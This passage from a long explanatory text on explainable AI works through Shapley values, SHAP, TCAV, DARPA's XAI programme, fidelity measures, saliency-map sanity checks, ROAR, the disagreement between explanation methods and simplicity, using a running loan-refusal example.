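$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the amount that fact $i$ adds when the facts in $T$ are already there. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those facts come before $i$. So the formula averages what fact $i$ contributes over every possible order of adding the facts one at a time.

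For the refused applicant, take an applicant with none of the three facts as the baseline. The score has to rise from 0.10 to 0.90, and the three facts can arrive in six orders:

| Order | M adds | D adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, S | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| M, S, D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| D, M, S | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| D, S, M | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| S, M, D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| S, D, M | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
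| Average | 0.242 | 0.267 | 0.292 |

The formula gives the same result for the missed payment: (1/3 × 0.40) + (1/6 × 0.25) + (1/6 × 0.30) + (1/3 × 0.05) = 0.242. Before rounding, the three averages add up to exactly 0.80, the full rise.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the features' numbers add up to the model's actual output, here 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90.
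- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's number does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties, given a fixed way of representing absent features. LIME's usual weighting, which Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen by judgement, can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. With this weighting, the regression must match the "none" and "all three" rows of the loan table exactly, and the other six rows get equal weight.

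The condition about absent features strongly affects the values. SHAP normally treats an absent fact as unknown instead of false, and starts from the model's average prediction. If all eight combinations were equally common, that average would be 0.5125, leaving 0.3875 to divide: about 0.077 for the missed payment, 0.146 for high debt and 0.165 for the short time in the job. The missed payment's share of the total would fall from 30% to 20%. Both sets are correct Shapley values, so the uniqueness theorem can't be used to choose between them. The earlier set compares the applicant with someone who has nothing on file, and this one compares the applicant with the average applicant.

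The numbers are also easy to misread as predictions. The score without the missed payment is 0.85 in the table, but subtracting the missed payment's 0.242 from 0.90 gives about 0.66.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. In practice, SHAP relies on sampling, and often on the assumption that the features are independent.

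### TCAV

LIME and SHAP assign a number to each part of an input. In a photograph, those parts are pixels or patches, and people rarely think in terms of patches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of questions people would rather ask about an image classifier, such as whether the concept "human" mattered, and whether it mattered more than "glass" or "paper".

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, a method for testing whether a concept such as stripes affects a network's score for a class such as "zebra". The analyst collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and records how one layer of the network responds to each. A simple classifier then finds the direction in those responses that separates the striped pictures from the others. TCAV shifts the layer's response to each zebra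 photograph slightly in that direction and counts how often the "zebra" score goes up. Analysts can define concepts after training, using only examples. The explanation uses words people already know, but it covers only the concepts somebody thought to test.

### Pressure from outside the laboratory

Automated decisions became a public issue while researchers were working on these methods. In May 2016, the US news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, the reoffending score with the secret formula, using records from one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had been rated as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black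 defendants. In July, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing, with warnings attached, although a defendant had objected that the secrecy prevented any challenge to its accuracy.

ProPublica's comparison needed only scores and outcomes, so the dispute over bias was not strictly about explanation. But defendants could not find out the reason for a particular score. COMPAS became a standard example in papers on explanation, and researchers later compared it with a short rule list.

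The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in April 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about how much this requires, but the regulation gave researchers a reason to look for explanations that a company could give without publishing its model. The best-known paper on counterfactual explanations has the regulation in its title.

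Saliency maps date from 2013 and LIME from February 2016, so the technical work began before these events. The events did bring in people with a different need. Unlike Zeiler and Fergus, who could rebuild a network they disliked, a defendant or loan applicant has to accept the result.

### DARPA's XAI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software tools. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and needs to understand the reasons for them. This user should be able to get answers to six questions, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" DARPA expected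 to fund 8 to 12 development teams, at roughly 0.8 to 2 million dollars per team each year.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the three strategies these teams pursued. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that they learned more explainable features. "Interpretable models" meant learning more structured or causal models from the start. "Model induction" meant inferring an approximate model from a black box's behaviour, as LIME does. A widely copied chart presented these strategies as a way to avoid a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The chart was "notional", meaning that it was not based on measurements, and whether the trade-off is real remains disputed.

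In the end there were eleven development teams, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. The teams could choose between two kinds of problem. In one, an intelligence analyst decides which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and in the other, an operator decides when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation, in which people did the same task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, or with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. The planned measures were:

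- satisfaction: users' ratings of how clear and useful the explanation was;
- mental model: whether users understood the system and could predict what it would do;
- task performance: whether explanations improved users' decisions;
- trust: whether users relied on the system when they should;
- correctability: whether users could find and correct errors, which counted as "extra credit".

This was a more serious attempt to test explanations on people than most of the field had made. It focused mainly on comprehensibility and actionability, though none of the five measures directly compares an explanation with the model.

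The user studies involved about 12,700 people, most of them unsupervised participants recruited through services such as Mechanical Turk. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek summarised DARPA's conclusions in 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that did not. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Letting users give a system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone.

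The preference for explanations is the least informative of these results, since people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. The finding about wrong answers is more encouraging, although a user doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, so the size of the benefits is hard to judge.

Explanations by example helped radiologists predict an algorithm's output for a chest scan, and they did this more accurately than they predicted whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had come to understand the algorithm, which is different from diagnosing the patient. In another study, researchers used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier relied on appropriate evidence, and raised its accuracy on bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

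### What researchers studied afterwards

DARPA's emphasis on user studies did not become normal practice in machine learning. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024 at three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, while 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. They also found that 56% claimed to test fidelity and 11% included a user study.

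The researchers counted the papers by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. That is accurate enough to establish that new methods dominate, but the two figures of 11% could be off by a fair amount. The analysis also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

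Research topics had also changed. Concept-based explanations, which include TCAV and the newer sparse autoencoders used on language models, were the subject of 31% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the computations inside a network, accounted for 19%, and feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, for 18%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, 71% of whom had used feature attribution. The respondents named 16 attribution techniques. When asked why they chose a method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% that it was popular, and 29% that rigorous research supported it. Only 9% named regulatory compliance as a goal, far fewer than wanted to understand data, increase trust or debug a model.

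Most respondents were satisfied, with 44% saying the method had helped significantly and 32% moderately. Yet 44% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had not checked whether theirs were correct, which makes the reported satisfaction hard to interpret. The sample was also small, 71% of respondents worked in academia, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

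Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what those methods should achieve. They answer the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory following later, by arguing that anyone could see deep learning's progress in falling error rates on shared benchmarks. Research on explanation has no comparable measure, and one of the open problems they list is what the "ImageNet" for explainable AI would be.

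## Fidelity: whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model does, which can mean either the model's outputs or the process that produces them. An explanation can sound convincing without matching either.

### Outputs, process and plausibility

Suppose the lender runs one of two programs. The first looks up the applicant's row in the loan table and compares the score with 0.50. The second refuses at once if it finds a missed payment, and otherwise refuses only if the applicant has both high debt and a short time in the job. Both make the same eight decisions. The rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment, and anyone with both high debt and a short time in the job" matches the outputs of both programs but describes how only the second works.

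Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the stricter standard. For them, a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The difficulty is that nobody can read a neural network's reasoning directly and compare it with an explanation, so researchers test for a match indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use relied on three assumptions:

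- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should therefore stay much the same when the input changes slightly and the output does not.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation marks as important should therefore change the output.

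Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and none is safe to rely on. The lender's two programs are a counterexample to the first. The loan table is a counterexample to the third, because the effect of a missed payment depends on the other two facts.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate program trained on human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions in text. The text will probably sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing ties those reasons to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

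They conclude that people should not rate the fidelity of explanations. Anyone who knew enough about the model to judge would not need the explanation, so the ratings can only measure how plausible it seems. Comparing explanations with the reasons people would give also measures plausibility, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction ought to look wrong.

An explanation that helps people do better at a task is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had relied on.

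*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by the same two researchers, argues that trying to make AI explanations plausible is an ethical issue, because plausibility serves the explainer's interest in persuading people. Yet many practitioners check plausibility. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the most common way to evaluate explanations was to compare them with expert knowledge, which 44% of respondents had done. If an explanation and an expert disagree, the explanation may be wrong, but it may also accurately describe a bad model. An expert on wolves would reject "there is snow in the background" as a reason for calling an animal a wolf, even if it was the model's real reason.

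### Four measures

The simplest measure is the one that Craven and Shavlik used for TREPAN, the share of cases on which a surrogate $g$ and the model $f$ make the same decision:

$$\text{agreement}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\,[\,g(x_i)=f(x_i)\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two decisions about case $x_i$ are the same and 0 if they differ. The result depends on how common each case is. TREPAN's one-question tree for the lender matched the model on seven of the eight rows, or 87.5%, when all rows were equally common. If 40% of applicants had high debt and a short time in the job but no missed payment, the same tree would agree with the model only 60% of the time.

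The other three measures use the model's score, $s$, and test an explanation of one case, $x$. The formulas are those given by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Infidelity applies to feature attributions. It treats the attributed numbers, $\phi$, as predictions of how far the score will fall when the input changes by some amount $I$, and averages the squared errors:

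$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\right)^2\right]$$

Lower infidelity is better. If each change removes one of the refused applicant's three facts, chosen at random, the numbers we get by taking away one fact at a time (0.05 for M, 0.30 for D and 0.35 for S) predict the effect of every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0. SHAP's numbers, measured from an applicant with nothing on file (0.242, 0.267 and 0.292), have an infidelity of about 0.014, mainly because they overstate the effect of removing the missed payment.

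If the only change tested is removing all three facts at once, the score falls by 0.80. SHAP's numbers add up to 0.80, so their infidelity is 0. The other set adds up to 0.70, and its infidelity is 0.01. The ranking of the two explanations has reversed, although the formula is the same.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to an explanation that picks out a set of features, $R$, as the reason for an output. Sufficiency is the score lost when only those features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the score lost when they are removed:

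$$\text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $x^{R}$ is the case with only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the case without them. A low sufficiency value is good because it means the chosen features nearly produce the output on their own, and a high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the output depended on those features. The refused applicant's score is 0.90, and the table below gives both measures for every reason that names one or two facts.

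| Reason given | Score with only these facts | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these facts | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| M and D | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| M and S | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| D and S | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the lender can name only one fact, the missed payment is the best reason by sufficiency but the worst by comprehensiveness, which ranks the short time in the job best. If the lender can name two, the best pair by sufficiency leaves out the missed payment, while the two pairs tied for best by comprehensiveness both include it.

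This happens because the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal, and so is high debt combined with a short time in the job. An explanation does well on sufficiency if it includes either the missed payment or both of the other facts. To do well on comprehensiveness, it has to include the missed payment and at least one of the other two, so that removing those facts prevents the refusal.

### Whether one of the measures is right

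The conflict also occurs outside this table. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and three explanations of one output, and found that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different explanation best. Adding a feature never lowered this model's score, so the conflict does not depend on erratic model behaviour.

They trace such conflicts to three choices that every measure of this kind makes:

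- Comparisons: which altered inputs to try. Sufficiency uses the input with only the chosen features, while infidelity can use any collection of changes.
- Assessment: what counts as a good result for the explanation. For comprehensiveness it is a large fall in the score, and for infidelity a fall close to the predicted one.
- Aggregation: how to combine the results. Most measures take an average, but one takes the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

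Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in these terms without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some of the measures are closely related. For example, one widely used test of heat maps deletes the highest-ranked regions of an image step by step and averages the fall in the score. It assesses each result exactly as comprehensiveness does and differs only in the comparisons it makes.

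Shanklin and colleagues think the general idea of fidelity does not determine these choices. Fidelity is a kind of accuracy, and we can check accuracy only once we know what the explanation claims. "We refused you because you missed a payment" could mean that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, which is true, or that the lender would have approved the application without it, which is false, since the score would still have been 0.85. They would settle which meaning applies by asking what the explanation is for, and they apply this approach to the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse.

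The loan table is evidence against the alternative view, that one standard of fidelity is correct and the various measures capture it more or less accurately. We know all eight scores and calculated both measures exactly, but the two measures still rank the reasons differently, so measurement error cannot explain the disagreement.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each give absurd results for some models, so neither is simply the correct measure. If a lender refuses anyone with either of two facts on file, and an applicant has both, removing one fact changes nothing. Each fact therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero, although the two are the only grounds for the refusal. Sufficiency fails when two facts count only in combination, because either fact alone then scores no better than an irrelevant one.

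A stronger reply uses the stricter definition of fidelity, as a match with the model's process. On that definition, score changes after altering inputs are only indirect evidence, and we could settle the question by looking inside the model. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this rival definition, but their framework covers only measures that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so it is not very surprising that the eight measures share one idea of accuracy.

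Looking inside the program settles some cases. If the lender runs the second program, which stops as soon as it finds a missed payment, "M" is the true reason for this refusal and "S" is false, because the program never checked how long the applicant had been in the job. If the lender runs the first program, which looks up a row using all three facts together, we still can't tell which fact to name, even from a complete description of the process. So fidelity seems to leave choices open when we measure it by behaviour, but only for some programs when we measure it by process.

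A practical weakness of this account is that if several measures are legitimate, a company can choose the one that makes its explanations look best. Shanklin and colleagues answer that evaluators should state their choices and justify each one based on the setting. In their case study, this approach gave good grounds for choosing which approved applicant to compare with the refused one, but it did not settle how to treat facts that act in combination.

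### Networks with scrambled weights

Some explanations fail the much weaker requirement that they depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, starting from the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after.

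Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM's heat maps changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed, even when the network had lost everything it had learned. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also hardly changed.

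Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps of a bird still looked like the bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the information about which pixels counted for and against the category disappeared almost immediately. The method multiplies its gradients by a term that depends on the image itself, so the bird's outline appears regardless of what the network has learned.

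In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess when given new images. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

The researchers compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines without a trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. Outlines in a photograph tend to coincide with the object, so people see the object highlighted and assume that the network used that part of the image.

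Two later papers showed that the test must be used carefully. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. The researchers built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a map could not succeed just by highlighting whatever was there. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, and the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.

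*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reported two further problems. Scrambling a network from the top down tends to leave the same internal channels strongly active, so even a good map should change only partly. Uninformative maps, whose pixels vary independently of one another, easily score well because they look different each time.

The test is still useful for rejecting methods. A map that really stays the same whatever the network has learned cannot help anyone find faults in that learning. But passing is weak evidence of fidelity, and how much a map changes is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

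### Removing pixels and retraining

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are easy to apply to the loan table because removing a fact just gives us another row. Removing part of a photograph is harder. If we paint the important pixels grey and the network fails, it may be because the network lost evidence it needed, or because it was not trained on pictures with grey patches.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like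 these.

Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network before measuring the damage:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and an edge filter. The better the method, the further accuracy should fall.

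The researchers tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on all three collections at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help. But two similar methods, which average the squares of those maps or take their variance, far outperformed the random ranking.

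The main limitation, as Hooker and colleagues pointed out, is that the retrained network is not the one that the explanation was about. If a dog's ears and tail provide the same information in a photograph, the original network may have used only the ears. A map that correctly highlights the ears would then score poorly, because the retrained network can learn to use the tail.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious problem with ROAR, which can give an excellent score to an explanation that uses no information about the model. They removed pixels from bird photographs at random, either scattered across the image or in a single rectangle. With 90% of the pixels gone, retrained networks were 62.0% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered and 5.3% accurate when they formed a rectangle. ROAR treats lower accuracy after retraining as a sign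 of a better explanation, so it would rate the random rectangle highly.

They then blurred the maps from existing methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring can't add information about the network, since it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a revised version of the benchmark, though many of the differences were small.

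This makes the success of ROAR's two winners harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that those two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Some of the winners' advantage may come from the shape of the regions they removed rather than from a better account of the network. The basic methods' poor results are also harder to interpret, because their scattered maps put them at a disadvantage.

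### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, which is a concern if no test of fidelity is fully reliable. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods. Of these, 88% routinely used several methods on the same prediction, and 84% had often seen the results conflict. They minded when two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

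Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. One is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and a stricter one counts only the shared features that also have the same rank in both. They applied six explanation methods to models trained on reoffending records, German credit applications, news articles and photographs.

On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, the amount of disagreement depended on whether the methods scored large patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels with a correlation of only 0.001. Disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression. It was stronger on the credit data, which had 20 features,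 than on the reoffending data, which had seven.

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. Their most common reason (33%) was that they believed one method was inherently better, for example because its paper was more recent or its theory more rigorous. They said almost as often (32%) that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

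The best-known figure from this research is that 86% of practitioners either resolve such conflicts by a personal rule of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. It comes from the 14 people in the online study who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a favourite method or some other rule, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The finding is believable, but such a small sample makes the percentage very imprecise.

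LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be correct, because they answer different questions. LIME describes the model near one case, while SHAP divides up the difference from an average case. But users often take them as answers to the same question.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove fidelity either. For the refused applicant, LIME, SHAP and removing one fact at a time all rank the short time in the job first and the missed payment last, yet the missed payment is the best single reason when judged by sufficiency. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This removes the conflict that users notice, but it doesn't establish that the shared explanation is right. People can also design a model or a post-hoc explanation to mislead the reader.

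### An impossibility theorem

Researchers often recommend SHAP and integrated gradients because of their mathematical guarantees. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these guarantees make the methods unreliable for some of the questions people most want to answer. The first, completeness, is essentially SHAP's local accuracy, where the numbers assigned to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of baseline cases. The second is linearity. If the model adds up separate effects for each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if it were the model's only feature.

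The questions concern what the model would do if one feature changed a little. Would a higher income raise or lower this applicant's score? Does the model respond at all to a watermark on an X-ray? Bilodeau and colleagues treat each of these as a test between two hypotheses, in which the user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its numbers,

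$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature, income. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If both are 0.40, income gets an attribution of zero, whether the score near this applicant rises steeply with income, falls steeply or stays flat. In the general proof, the researchers fix the model's behaviour near the case however they like, then adjust its behaviour far away until the attribution equals any number they choose.

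The theorem depends on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over a range around the case, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include one that behaves in the chosen way nearby and bends as required elsewhere.

Ordinary neural networks with numerical inputs satisfy both. The loan table does not satisfy the first, because its facts can only be yes or no. Linear models do not satisfy the second, and these methods give the right answer for them.

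This worst-case result shows that a user can't rule out being misled without knowing more about the model, but real training might never produce the awkward models used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues looked into this in two ways. First, they drew models at random from a family of curves too simple for the theorem to apply. The attribution had the wrong sign in a quarter to a half of cases.

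Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at identifying which way a feature pushed the output and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because the researchers asked about single pixels, which few users care about. The tests on tables are closer to how people use these methods.

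Despite the theorem, SHAP's numbers still correctly divide the gap between one case and the average, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user who can run the model can also test the changes in question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with about 20,000 runs, a user could detect a model's response to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Their guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the lender's applicant, a user would need to try only eight rows.

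### Newer methods and the same yardsticks

Some recent methods do better on these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes. When the researchers repeated Adebayo and colleagues' test by scrambling the network's weights, the classifier's maps changed strongly. Given the replies to that test, this result rules out the worst kind of failure but doesn't show that the maps are accurate.

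*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations based on concepts, such as "fur" or "ears". Several earlier methods find concepts automatically by compressing a network's internal responses to many images into a few recurring patterns. To test whether the patterns keep what the network needs, Bhusal and colleagues took images that the network had classified correctly, rebuilt its responses from the patterns alone, and ran the rest of the network on the rebuilt responses. With CRAFT, a leading method, the network recognised only 40% of the trains.

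FACE finds its concepts in a similar way but adds a penalty whenever the rebuilt responses lead to a different prediction. With FACE's concepts, the network kept 100% accuracy in every class the researchers compared. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. Even if the head seems more plausible, that isn't evidence that the network relied on it.

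FACE does improve on CRAFT, but the comparison favored it, because its designers built it to preserve predictions and then tested whether it did. They also report better results when they deleted the most important concepts or added them back one by one, which are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These tests all measure the network's outputs, and two sets of concepts could preserve every prediction but describe the network's process differently.

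Fidelity measures have improved less than explanation methods. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some fidelity measures were too unreliable for real use. A November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls fidelity an open validation problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

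Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should stop asking whether a method is faithful or not. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They thought it more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and then decide whether that is enough for the purpose. CRAFT's 40% on trains is a result of this kind, since it shows that users shouldn't rely on CRAFT's explanations of how that network classifies trains.

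## Simplicity: how much an explanation may leave out

If every explanation shorter than the model omits something, someone has to decide how much it may omit. Researchers usually measure simplicity by counting the conditions in a rule or the features with nonzero weight in a feature attribution. They can also count the words or symbols in the whole description, or the new concepts a reader has to keep in mind.

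### What to count

These counts can rank the same two explanations differently. Both of the following rules reproduce all eight of the lender's decisions:

- "Refuse if there is a missed payment, or high debt with a short time in the job."
- "Refuse if there is a missed payment or the applicant is overstretched. Overstretched means high debt with a short time in the job."

The version with "overstretched" has two conditions in its rule instead of three, so it is simpler by that count. But it adds a concept, and with the definition it takes 23 words instead of 17.

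The result also depends on the vocabulary. If the lender's staff already used the word "overstretched" and had a box for it on their forms, nobody would need the definition, and the rule that uses the word would also be shorter in length. In the extreme case, the lender could call everyone it refuses "unsuitable" and state a perfect rule with one condition, which would explain nothing. A count is therefore informative only if the vocabulary is fixed beforehand, preferably to words the reader knows.

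Kolmogorov complexity, a more general measure, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, notes that it is difficult to apply to everyday explanations. It also still depends on vocabulary. Switching to another programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, but for something as short as the lender's rule, that amount could be larger than the rule itself.

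Counting features has a different weakness, because it treats a tiny weight the same as a large one. Bhusal and colleagues instead measure how concentrated the weights are, using the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all the weights are equal and rises as a few of them dominate. For the refused applicant, removing one fact at a time gives weights of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35, and a Gini index of about 0.29. SHAP gives weights of 0.242, 0.267 and 0.292, and an index of about 0.04. Both explanations list three features, but by this measure the first is much simpler. Bhusal and colleagues assume that more concentrated explanations are easier to understand.

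Psychologists often measure simplicity by counting causes, and they face a similar choice about which causes to count. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* gives the example of Chris, who is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome would explain both symptoms with one cause, while insomnia and a poor appetite would explain them with two. If depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite, the explanation would have three causes, but only the depression would be unexplained. In four experiments, people's preferences depended on the number of unexplained causes, not the total.

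### One condition or three

If explanations can use only the lender's three facts, we can calculate exactly how much fidelity each extra condition adds. The table shows the highest fidelity possible for each number of conditions. We measure fidelity as the share of cases in which the explanation agrees with the lender's decision, treating all eight cases as equally common.

| Conditions | A rule that does as well as any | Cases matched |
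|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse everyone | 5 of 8 |
| 1 | Refuse if there is a missed payment | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | Refuse if there is a missed payment or high debt | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | Refuse if there is a missed payment, or high debt with a short time in the job | 8 of 8 |

The first condition adds two cases, the second adds none, and the third adds the last case, so the choice is between using one condition and using all three.

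The one-condition rule is wrong in one of the eight cases, an applicant with high debt and a short time in the job but no missed payment. The rule predicts approval, but this applicant scores 0.85 and the lender refuses. This error matters a great deal to the applicant in the running example, who has all three facts on file, because if the missed payment drops off the record and nothing else changes, the rule will wrongly predict approval.

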